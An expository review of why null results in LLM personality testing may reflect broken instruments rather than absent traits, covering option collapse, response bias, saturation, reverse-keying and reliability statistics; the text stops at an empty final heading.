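# Null results in LLM psychometrics: what a study must show before "no effect" counts as evidence about the model

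## What a null result is and what else could produce it

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that builds tests for traits nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion or anxiety, and checks whether the tests work. Since about 2022, researchers have been giving the same tests to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually choose a Big Five questionnaire, which scores a respondent on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers use the scores to compare models, and sometimes to guess how a model will behave once people rely on it.

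A null result is a finding of no trait, no difference, no effect or no association. It may be a true and useful fact about the model, or it may come from the instrument. The instrument is everything between the model and the score: the items, prompt, answer options, readout and scoring rule. An absent trait and a broken instrument can produce the same score, so a reader can't tell them apart from the score alone.

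### From item to trait score

A questionnaire consists of items, short statements about the respondent. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait being measured, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (Song, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gave five models a set of items in which "Make friends easily" is a forward-keyed extraversion item and "Prefer to be alone" is a reverse-keyed one. Test designers mix the two kinds so that a person who agrees with everything does not score as an extravert.

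The researcher then puts the item in a prompt. Song and colleagues' template presents the item as a statement about the model, asks how accurately it describes the model, lists five options from "Very Accurate" (A) to "Very Inaccurate" (E), and ends with the words "I choose option". Whatever the model produces next counts as its answer.

The readout is the method a researcher uses to get the model's answer. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A researcher with access to those probabilities can take the most probable of the permitted options, or average the options weighted by their probabilities. Alternatively, the researcher can search the model's written response for a letter or number. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, ranked the log probabilities of the options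 and put each item in a separate prompt so that no answer could influence the next.

The last step is scoring. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full agreement, a forward-keyed answer counts as it stands and a reverse-keyed answer counts as 6 minus the answer. Disagreeing (2) with "Prefer to be alone" therefore counts as 4 for extraversion. The trait score is the mean over all the items for that trait.

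In a hypothetical study, researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on extraverted dialogue. They give the base model and the fine-tuned model ten extraversion items, five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed, to answer from 1 to 5. Both models score 3.0, and the researchers conclude that training did not change extraversion.

A model can score 3.0, which looks like a moderate personality, by giving the same answer *c* to all ten items regardless of their content. If five of the items are reverse-scored, it gets *c* on five and 6 − *c* on the other five, so its mean is (5*c* + 5(6 − *c*)) / 10 = 3 for any *c*. Song and colleagues found something very close to this in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model. It chose "Very Accurate" on 98.89% of items, yet its mean extraversion score of 3.23, taken alone, would have looked fairly ordinary next to the human average of 3.41.

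### The dispute over questionnaires

Serapio-García and colleagues made the main early case for using questionnaires on models. They gave 18 models two Big Five inventories, one of 300 items and one of 44, and 11 tests of related constructs. They varied the surrounding prompt 1,250 ways, partly by having each model answer as the person in a short self-description. They judged some models' scores reliable and valid under specific prompts, with stronger evidence for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions.

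Three studies from the same year reached the opposite conclusion. Song and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, which makes no difference to people, and the scores changed. Extraversion for OPT-13B fell from 3.24 to 2.77 and neuroticism from 3.55 to 2.38. When they removed the option letters, the scores stopped changing, but only because each model then gave the same answer to almost every question. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) tested ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models with three prompts that three earlier teams had each considered suitable, and mostly got significantly different scores for the same model. They also objected that Serapio-García and colleagues had produced their sample by asking one model to play many characters, which they compared to validating a test on one person who takes it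 many times in different roles. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that models agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted, and could not recover the five-factor structure of human answers from the models' answers.

The dispute is still open in 2026, though recent evidence favours the critics. Serapio-García's team published *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, and profiling has continued since. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) covers nine current models and seven instruments. But Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, trace most of the variation among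 56 models to response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one label regardless of the item. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, checked six defining features of personality against the literature and concluded that models fully meet none of them.

The critics have mostly shown that the questionnaires do not measure stable dispositions in models, not that models have none. Song and colleagues answer the question in their title with "We Don't Know!", and Sühr and colleagues explicitly allow that models may have a trait that human tests fail to capture.

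### Four kinds of null

Which fault matters most depends on which claim the null is supposed to support.

A study may find no stable trait because scores change between sessions or prompts, or because items meant to measure the same thing do not correlate with one another. The conclusion would be that the model has no such disposition. Zierahn and colleagues reach this kind of conclusion, but their evidence is stronger against consistency across situations than against stability over time. They cite many studies in which the prompt changed the scores. They found few data on stability over time, partly because researchers had not reported test–retest coefficients, and they call the evidence inconclusive. They still count stability as an unmet criterion, along with consistency, even though this is a gap in the evidence.

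A study may compare several models and find no difference between them. This could mean that the models share a character, perhaps because their developers train them towards similar ideals. Zierahn and colleagues' review leans towards this reading, reporting that most studies describe models as open, conscientious, agreeable and low in neuroticism. But if every model answers near the top of the scale, their scores can differ only slightly, even if the models really differ. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of LLM research in psychology, lists restricted variance among the threats to such studies. It compares the problem to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water, where the reading stays at its maximum and gives almost no information about the water.

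The third kind of null, the one in the invented study, is the claim that an intervention, such as training, a prompt or an internal manipulation, did not change the trait. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) contains a real example. The study gave a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-4o under 100 personas, before and after two kinds of fine-tuning that it labels "insecure" and "secure". Susceptibility, one of its two metrics, rose by 88% after the insecure training and by 1% after the secure training. Robustness, the other metric, fell by 57% after the secure training. The null result for secure fine-tuning therefore applies only to susceptibility, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that secure fine-tuning does not affect questionnaire responses.

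The last kind of null result is finding no link between self-report and behaviour. If a model's score on risk-taking items is unrelated to the risks it takes in a game, readers might conclude that models' descriptions of themselves are empty. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested for such a link in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, using 11 models and four behavioural tasks. They computed 88 correlations between Big Five traits and behaviour, each for one model, task and trait. Three were significant, and only one of those had the expected sign.

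Small samples do not explain this well. With about 54 observations per correlation, a true correlation of 0.20 (roughly the upper limit between broad traits and specific behaviour in people) would reach significance only about 30% of the time, so any single correlation is weak evidence. But if the true correlation were 0.20 in all 88 tests, about 27 should have been significant in the right direction.

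What did change the result was the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues also used items based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory that concerns intentions towards one specific act. On the same models, in the same kind of session, these items correlated with behaviour at 0.22 for risk-taking in a card game, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty. The Big Five null was thus at least partly a fact about the Big Five. (Only partly, because the model's own answers were still in the conversation when it did the task and may have primed it. In separate conversations the link for sycophancy collapsed.)

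Self-report can also fail to track behaviour when the questionnaire is designed for LLMs rather than humans. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used constructs derived from how models behave, yet self-report barely tracked human ratings of that behaviour. The paper treats the gap as a property of LLM self-report, but on one construct close to helpfulness, the correlation depended on who rated the behaviour. It was 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings and 0.18 with human ratings.

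### Where the chain can break

Lin takes from measurement theory the requirement that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A null result is evidence about the attribute only if the second condition holds. That condition can fail at any step from item to score, even when the model has the attribute.

- The item may have no sensible application to a model ("I am the life of the party" is Zierahn and colleagues' example), or the model may mishandle its wording. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, every model separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed wording less sharply than people did. For several models the excess agreement came almost entirely from the reverse-keyed items. A model like that could become more extraverted, agree more with "Make friends easily",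 agree more with "Prefer to be alone" too, and show no change in its mean.
- The prompt may outweigh the item. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, varied the parts of the prompt separately for 13 small open models. In most of them, a new instruction or a new set of option symbols moved the answers further than a paraphrase of the item or of the persona. Some parts of the prompt hardly moved the smallest models at all, and Schwager and colleagues warn against calling this robustness: those models had failed to process the text in question.
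- Among the options, a model may favour a letter, a position or one end of the scale. The extreme form is option collapse, choosing one option on nearly every item. Five of Meyer and colleagues' 56 models gave the same number to all 300 items.
- The readout may discard the change. If training makes "agree" more probable but "neutral" remains the most probable option, a rule that records only the top option records nothing. The first token can also differ from the answer the same model would write out in full. Refusals are a further leak. Gupta and colleagues had to leave out PaLM and GPT-4 because neither would answer personality items, and *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* finds that refusals and unusable answers follow a pattern. Dropping them as if they were random may remove the very items on which two models differ.
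- Scoring can erase a trait through a plain coding error. Suppose the fine-tuned model in the invented study answers 5 to every forward-keyed item and 1 to every reverse-keyed one, as extraverted as the scale allows. If the authors forget to reverse the second five, its score is 3.0.
- The comparison of scores may be too imprecise to reveal a difference that exists.

A null result may also occur because the fine-tuning used too little data or too few steps to change the model. The questionnaire would then correctly show no change in the model's extraversion, but it would still be wrong to conclude that training on extraverted dialogue has no effect. To rule this out, a study needs a manipulation check, which is separate evidence that the training changed the model in the intended way.

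### Absence of evidence

Imprecision is the oldest of these problems, and the standard warning about it comes from medicine. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when its result was not statistically significant. Such a trial has usually failed to find a difference without showing that there is none.

One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. It enrolled 100 patients, although a sample-size calculation had called for 1,800. If the treatments had differed by the amount considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result, the same chance as if they did not differ at all, given the usual threshold. The investigators declared the treatments equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up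 to 20 percentage points. Another example concerns clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials found a significant result, but all 24 combined showed that the drugs cut mortality by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise the drugs' value because most of the trials had looked like failures.

Altman and Bland's remedy was to look at the size of the association and its confidence interval rather than the p-value alone. That isn't enough for language models, because data from them are so easy to collect. A researcher can draw 1,000 answers from one model in an afternoon, treat them as 1,000 respondents (Lin lists this among the common errors) and report a very narrow interval. If the model chose the same option throughout, that interval surrounds a number that has nothing to do with extraversion. Nobody doubts that a death would show up in a clinical trial's mortality figures,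 but it is uncertain whether a difference in extraversion would show up in a model's scores, so a study has to test that too.

A null result falls into one of three categories. It is an instrument failure if there was no usable measurement, however many answers the researcher collected. It is inconclusive if the instrument works but the data still allow effects large enough to matter. It is a supported null, or evidence of absence, only if the instrument has been shown to measure the trait and the data exclude every effect large enough to matter. An equivalence test checks the second of these conditions.

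The invented study reports only two scores of 3.0. Both models may be moderately extraverted, or both may have ignored the items. Without an interval, readers can't tell how large a change the ten items could have missed. The study claims a supported null, but its scores are consistent with all three verdicts.

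## Screening the distribution of chosen options

The cheapest check on a null result is to count the chosen options before scoring them. In the invented study of a model fine-tuned on extraverted dialogue, the counts look like this:

| Model | Items | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 forward-keyed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Base | 5 reverse-keyed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
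| Fine-tuned | 5 forward-keyed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 5 reverse-keyed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both models chose 4 on all ten items, and reverse-scoring turned those answers into the two unremarkable scores of 3.0.

### What to count

A researcher needs one such table for each model in each condition (each prompt, persona or stage of training), with a row per item if the model answered each item more than once. Separate tables are needed because pooling can hide a collapse. If one model always chooses 2 and another always chooses 4, the pooled table shows both options used equally.

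The quickest summary is the share of the commonest option, which is 100% for both invented models. Entropy uses the whole distribution. If *p*ₖ is the share of usable answers that fall on option *k*, then

H = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

and an unused option adds nothing to the sum. H is zero when every answer is the same, as it is for both invented models. It reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of options, when all options are equally common. For five options that is 2.32 bits. GPT-NeoX-20B, the model that nearly always chose "Very Accurate" in Song and colleagues' test, comes out at about 0.1 bits.

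A study should also report how many options the model never used and how many items had zero variance. Zero variance across repeats of the same prompt means very little at temperature zero, because that setting removes chance from the model's choice of words and the answer should be the same every time. Zero variance across prompts, personas or models is more serious, because an item that always gets the same answer can't contribute to any difference between them.

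None of these numbers is good or bad by itself. A model that picks options at random has nearly the maximum entropy, but its answers contain no information about extraversion. Entropy is only 1 bit for a model that answers 5 to every forward-keyed item and 1 to every reverse-keyed one, even though its answers are perfectly consistent with the keying. The table above has separate rows for the two keys so that readers can distinguish these cases.

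Refusals and unparseable answers need their own column, as a share of all prompts sent. Suppose a model answers a ten-item extraversion scale, scored from 1 to 5, by choosing 4 every time, but refuses two of the five reverse-keyed items. Its mean is then (5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / 8 = 3.25 instead of 3.0. It will seem more extraverted than a model that also always chooses 4 but refuses nothing, and the difference comes entirely from the refusals.

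Refusal rates also depend heavily on the format. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim et al., 2024) reports refusal rates averaged over eight models. On a standard 44-item Big Five questionnaire, the models refused 53.9% of the time when they answered freely and 30.8% when they chose from a list. On the paper's own items, which describe a situation and offer four courses of action, the rates were 3.1% and 0.0%. The eight models were GPT-3.5 and seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the gap between formats is more useful than the percentages themselves, which are a poor guide to how often current models refuse.

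A low failure rate is weak evidence that the answers are good. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid* (a different paper from *Probable but Not Valid*), obtained complete, in-range answers from 99.2% of 22,291 calls, excluding calls that ended in an API error, but the answers still had serious problems, described below. Their software also clipped out-of-range values and retried after failures. This is reasonable, but researchers should report whether they calculated the parsing rate from first attempts or from the repaired data.

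### How an effect disappears

If a model chooses the same option in every condition, its answers can't be correlated with people's. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether shoppers would buy instant noodles under 12 different promotions, and correlated the models' purchase rates with those of people who had taken the same survey in 2010. Four models predicted a purchase under every promotion, so their rates had zero variance and the correlation was undefined. A researcher who enters an undefined correlation as zero reports a null result that the data don't support.

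The average error would not have revealed that these four models always predicted a purchase. It was 0.048 for each of them, the same as for GPT-5.2, whose answers varied. About 95% of people in this survey bought, so a model that always predicts a purchase is wrong only about 5% of the time.

Next-token probabilities have a similar problem, saturation. They seem to give a graded answer from a single prompt, but the gradation is lost when one option takes nearly all the probability. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports this problem with a test from survey research. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. The share of respondents who gave different answers about the two men hardly changed with the order (22.1% and 22.5%). Earlier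 researchers had found the same near-equality across 72 datasets.

Kang tested one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 18 pairs of two-option questions. Technical checks confirmed that each answer label was a single token, that the two labels took practically all of the probability, and that sampled answers agreed with the computed probabilities in spot checks. Kang decided in advance to call a pair saturated if one option had a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the points where the model answers. Seventeen of the 18 pairs were saturated. Eight pairs could also be tested with a prompt that asked the model to answer as a survey respondent, and seven of those were still saturated.

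For five of the 18 pairs, the disagreement rates in the two orders differed by no more than 0.02, which superficially resembles the human pattern. But in three of those five, the answers barely changed with the order, and the rates must match when the answers don't change. Kang treats verdicts on saturated pairs as only weakly interpretable because very different processes could have produced them.

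A saturated instrument can miss a moderate effect and exaggerate a larger one. Suppose a model favours "yes" over "no" with log-odds of 6, a probability of about 0.998. If training lowers the log-odds by 1, the probability falls to about 0.993, a change of less than half a percentage point. Starting from an even split, the same change would take the probability from 0.50 to 0.27. But a change in log-odds large enough to cross the midpoint flips the answer. In Kang's data, changing to the survey-respondent prompt moved one pair's difference in disagreement rates from −0.01 to −1.00, the most extreme value possible.

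Narrowed range is milder and probably more common. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 items on work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these people (up to 11 fields, such as age, role and education) and had each model fill in the questionnaire as each person. For every item, they divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers. The median model had a ratio of 0.55 on the work-performance items and 0.47 on the engagement items. Models used the endpoints of the scale less than people did and the midpoint more. Neither an instruction to avoid the bias nor examples of real human answers eliminated the difference.

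An instrument can still be useful when a model's answers have only half the human spread. The human answers came from 263 different people, while a model had only a few facts about each of them, so we should expect even a responsive model to lose some spread. Changing only the persona's job from managerial to non-managerial, or the reverse, still shifted the scores by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. Changing only the persona's gender shifted them by 0.06, and the human data show no gender difference. This near-null is fairly believable because the job result shows that the questionnaire could register a change in the persona.

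The choice of effect size matters more when the spread is small. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also divided each average shift by the spread of the shifts across personas, a common way to standardise a before-and-after difference. By that measure the gender effect for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.40, which sounds moderate but amounted to 0.10 human standard deviations. The standardised effect can be large even when the shift is tiny, if the model moves every persona by about the same amount, while a real effect measured in scale points can look small if the model uses a narrow range of the scale. A study should therefore report both measures.

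Narrowing is most damaging when the missing options are the ones in which the effect would appear. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared the answers of 6,245 adults with those of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, answering as 1,300 Korean personas. The 14 items covered digital skills, seven on computers and seven on mobile devices, with four options from "not at all" to "very much". People chose "not at all" in 21.5% of answers to the computer items and 13.7% of answers to the mobile ones. The model chose it in 0.18% (16 of 9,100) and 0.30% (27 of 9,100), and never used it on five of the 14 items.

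The model still rarely chose the lowest option when the persona called for it. Song and Hong told the model that 25 of the personas had not used the internet in the past month. For those personas, it chose the lowest option on 17% of the computer items and the second-lowest on 75%. The 374 real people who reported the same thing chose the lowest option 78% of the time. The information evidently affected the model's answers, but a study using its answers to compare people with weak skills and people with none would have found a much smaller difference than exists.

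### Why high reliability does not clear the instrument

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to different items rise and fall together. For *k* items it is

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σₜ²)

where Σσᵢ² is the sum of the item variances and σₜ² is the variance of the total score. Values above about .9 usually count as excellent. In Song and Hong's study alpha was .944 for the model on the computer items, against .965 for people, and .937 against .938 on the mobile items. A reader who saw only these figures would have had no reason to suspect that one of the four options had nearly disappeared.

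Alpha depends on the ratio of summed item variance to total-score variance (Σσᵢ² / σₜ²), so it hardly changes if both shrink by similar proportions. On the computer items, the model's summed item variance was 0.45 times the human one and its total-score variance 0.41 times. The human alpha of .965 implies a ratio of about 0.173. Multiplying that by 0.45/0.41 gives 0.190, which corresponds to an alpha of about .945, a drop of only 0.02 despite the loss of more than half the variance.

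The reason the two variances should shrink together is less obvious. In the Lithuanian audit, alpha was above the human value in 79% of combinations of model and subscale, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attributed this to the low variance itself. Song and Hong's results suggest that low variance alone is not enough. They used a Rasch model, which places respondents and items on one scale and uses the distance between them to predict how likely each option is. When they simulated human-like respondents with the language model's narrower spread of skill, alpha fell by about .055. The real drop was smaller because the language model's answers were also less noisy than human ones. On 12 of the 14 items, they varied around the Rasch prediction much less than expected under the Rasch model. When the researchers ran 200 personas three times, the answers for a given persona varied about a third as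 much as expected.

For a null result this is an awkward combination, since a model that answers almost mechanically from a persona's general outline will look highly reliable. Stability over repeats has the same weakness. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 31 models the same 30 personas 20 times, and 23 of them were at least as consistent as the published human benchmark. These models came from the same line-up that used about half the human spread. A model that always chooses 4 would repeat itself perfectly. (Its alpha would not exist, because the variance of the total score is zero and the formula divides by it.)

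### Validity indices from clinical tests

Clinical personality tests contain validity scales, which flag careless, defensive or exaggerated answering before anyone interprets the personality scores. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts six of these scales from the MMPI-3 and the PAI and applies them to data from 20 models and 524 problems. After most answers, each model chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on being right.

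| Index | What it measures | What a high value flags |
|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers the model keeps | Confidence that ignores errors |
| K | Share of wrong answers the model bets on | A stronger form of the same |
| F | Share withdrawn on items where at least 85% of models keep their answer | Excessive withdrawal |
| Fp | Share of correct answers withdrawn | Excessive withdrawal of good answers |
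| RBS | Withdrawal rate on correct answers minus the rate on wrong ones | Inverted judgement |
| TRIN | Share of the commoner choice, keep or withdraw | Fixed responding |

Four of the 20 models failed. In three of them, the decision to keep an answer had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (between −0.03 and 0.05), compared with an average of 0.18 for the 16 models that passed. The fourth, DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of −0.80, meaning that it mostly withdrew its correct answers and kept its wrong ones. Such a strong correlation is very informative, although Cacioli groups R1 with the other three as uninterpretable. R1's fault is different from answering the same way throughout, and a researcher could correct for it.

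Little of this transfers directly to trait questionnaires. L, K, Fp and RBS all require items with a correct answer, and items like "Make friends easily" don't have one. F requires only a consensus among models, but if most of the models have collapsed onto the same option, the consensus just reflects that collapse. TRIN does transfer, because it is the share of answers that go to the most common option on a two-option scale. Cacioli notes that the clinical scale of the same name measures something slightly different. The main thing a personality study can borrow is the order of work, interpreting a profile only after the answers have passed the screen.

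A model can pass the screen even when its answers are uninformative. Cacioli ran the indices on eight artificial response rules, and one passed even though it kept answers at random 80% of the time, regardless of whether they were right. The indices detect extreme patterns but not moderately biased guessing.

### Where to draw the line

If a model gives the same answer to every item, as five of Meyer and colleagues' 56 models did, its answers don't measure the trait, and no cut-off is needed to screen it out. For less extreme distributions, the published thresholds are mostly sensible conventions.

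Kang fixed the 0.99 threshold before running the test, and the result does not depend on the exact figure. Lowering it to 0.95 raises the count of saturated pairs from 17 to 18 out of 18 and leaves the persona count at seven of eight. But the study tested only one model and did not check whether unsaturated pairs would have detected an effect of known size. Song and Hong flag a scale for review when the lowest option attracts fewer than 5% of answers. They registered that rule after seeing their first results but before generating the later ones. In a follow-up check on three groups of people, low use of that option distinguished the model's answers from human answers in five of six comparisons. This supports using the rule to spot differences between the model and people, but it does not show whether the scale can register a change in a trait.

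Cacioli's thresholds have had the most testing. A model fails if L is at least 0.95, if F or Fp is at least 0.50, or if RBS is above zero. The same four models fail when the L threshold moves between 0.93 and 0.97, or when the F and Fp thresholds move between 0.40 and 0.60. Cacioli describes the work as a derivation study with no outside criterion, and cites a companion paper that reports validation against selective prediction, the practice of letting a model answer only when it is confident. Even if that validation holds up, it covers confidence judgements, so a researcher could not use it to work out how much option collapse a Big Five questionnaire can tolerate before it misses a change in extraversion.

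For a trait questionnaire, a researcher has to choose a threshold for judging the instrument adequate and defend it. Fixing the threshold before looking at the scores prevents the most obvious abuse, which is to judge the instrument by whether the null result is welcome. Reporting the result at two or three thresholds takes little extra work. It also helps to start with the smallest difference that would matter for the claim and work out how far the answers would have to move to produce it. On ten items scored from 1 to 5, moving one answer by one step changes the mean by 0.1, so a difference of 0.5 requires five such steps. If the base model already gives the most extraverted answer to eight of the ten items, only two answers can move up, and the design may be unable to show the effect however many times the researcher repeats it.

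If a result fails a threshold, researchers should test the instrument further before discarding the data. In the Lithuanian audit, for example, the models had about half the human spread but still responded to a change of job.

### Constant answers as a fact about the model

A model that always chooses 4 on extraversion items may be showing a real preference rather than a defect. Kang lists genuine strong preference as one possible cause of saturation, along with instruction training and a built-in bias towards one label, but the study could not separate them.

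Near-constant answers are sometimes a real finding about the model. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models scenarios in which two patients need the same scarce treatment and one of them has damaged their own health. Individual models often gave their most common answer in a majority of trials. Most people awarded a kidney to the less culpable patient, while the models tended to choose at random between the two. There is good reason to treat this pattern as a fact about the models. It persisted when the researchers asked each question in isolation, and it recurred in scenarios about lung cancer and hip replacement. The models' answers to a related question also followed the content closely, holding patients much less responsible when they had not known the risks.

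The answers in the invented study show nothing comparable. A firm disposition is compatible with repeating the same answer to the same question, but if that disposition is extraversion, it isn't compatible with giving the same answer to questions with opposite meanings. The study establishes that both models choose 4 in this format, which is useful for predicting how they will fill in this particular form, but it doesn't establish whether training changed their extraversion.

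Researchers can find out more by changing the format. When Song and Hong reversed the order of the options, use of the lowest category rose only to 0.40% on the computer items and 0.34% on the mobile ones, so the option's position in the list cannot be the main reason the model avoided it. The invented study could instead use situation-based items like those of Lee and colleagues, where the options are courses of action rather than points on an agreement scale. Option order can affect these items too, and swapping the positions still changed about a third of the answers in Lee and colleagues' tests. But if the fine-tuned model chose the sociable course more often than the base model, whatever the order of the options, the questionnaire would have produced the original null. If both models kept choosing one letter regardless of the situation, the researchers would still have no measurement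 of extraversion and should classify both attempts as instrument failures.

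## Separating the trait from response bias

Counting how often a model chooses each option catches one that always answers 4, but most models are less extreme. They favor one end of the scale while still responding partly to the item, so the entropy of their answers and the share of answers that go to the most common option can look acceptable even when this bias accounts for most of the answer. To interpret a null result from such a model, a researcher has to estimate the bias and the trait separately.

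### Two estimates from the same answers

Meyer and colleagues start with an equation for a single answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the raw answer before reverse-scoring, and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. Because k multiplies θ but not b, a strong trait raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while the bias moves both in the same direction.

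Averaging over enough items removes most of the noise. The mean raw answer is then F = θ + b on the forward-keyed items and R = 2m − θ + b on the reverse-keyed ones. Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extravert with no bias | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Extravert who leans towards agreeing | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
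| Both models in the invented study | 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Model that always chooses 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |

On a scale with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the trait estimate is the ordinary score. Reverse-scoring and averaging gives (F + 6 − R)/2, which equals 3 + (F − R)/2. The score in the invented study was therefore already the trait estimate. The study left out the bias of 1.0, which would have shown that both models agreed with everything and scored 3.0 because their agreement with the two kinds of item cancelled out.

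The method can't distinguish a model that always chooses the midpoint from a respondent who really is moderately extraverted. Both get a trait estimate of 3.0 and a bias estimate of zero, as the last row of the table shows. A low bias estimate doesn't show that the model read the items, so a researcher still needs to know how often it chose each option.

### How bias hides a trait or creates one

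If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the equation implies that the expected score is

θ + (1 − 2p)b

The bias cancels out when half the items are reverse-keyed, but all of it goes into the score when none are. Given only the five forward-keyed items, both models in the invented study would have scored 4.0, which might have been reported as extraversion. If training had instead moved a model from always choosing 3 to always choosing 4, its extraversion score would have risen by one point on those five items and fallen by one point on the five reverse-keyed items.

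A one-sided scale can also produce a false null. Suppose training raises the trait by 0.5 and lowers the model's general tendency to agree by 0.5. On forward-keyed items, the two changes cancel and the score does not change.

The formula has no upper limit, but the response scale stops at 5. Suppose a model has a bias of 2, and training raises its extraversion from 3 to 4. Before training, both raw means are 5. Afterwards the reverse-keyed mean falls to 4, but the forward-keyed mean stays at 5 because it can't rise to 6. The score goes from 3.0 to 3.5, so it shows only half of the change. With a bias of 3, the model answers 5 to every item before and after training, and the score doesn't change at all. Balanced keying removes a moderate bias from the score, but a strong enough bias keeps the score at the midpoint whatever the trait level is.

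### What Meyer and colleagues found

The same equation gives a test for a whole group of respondents. In a group of people who differ mainly in extraversion, those who agree more with "Make friends easily" agree less with "Prefer to be alone", so F and R correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree with anything, those who agree more with one statement agree more with the other, and the correlation is positive. Formally, if trait and bias are independent, the covariance of F and R is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait:

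Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

The sign of the correlation ρ shows whether the trait or the response bias has the larger variance. With enough items to make noise negligible, the bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of their combined variance.

Meyer and colleagues applied this test to a 300-item Big Five inventory. They had answers from 20,993 people and collected answers from 56 models. Of these models, 46 were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Each model counted as one respondent and was given each item in a fresh conversation, with sampling turned off.

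| Trait | 56 models | 51 models, without constant responders | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

The correlations have opposite signs for all five traits. Response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variance between models and 9–16% of the variance between people. Five models gave the same number to every item, which inflates the figure for models somewhat, but it is still about 78–87% for the other 51. Dropping the reverse-keyed items that contain awkward negations hardly changed the correlations, so the negations don't explain the result.

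Larger models seemed slightly less biased. Among the open models, the correlations between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none was significant. This null result is imprecise. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 in magnitude to be significant, and an observed −0.25 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.50 to 0.04. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism, but their bias on openness and extraversion was still about twice that of the median person. Capability probably reduces the bias, but a researcher can't assume that a leading model is free of it.

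A researcher also can't subtract the same correction from every model, because models lean in different directions. In people, the usual bias is acquiescence, a tendency to endorse an assertion whatever its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect. Models don't reliably show it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no", and notes that Braun's models leaned towards "no" in English.

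### Response orthogonality

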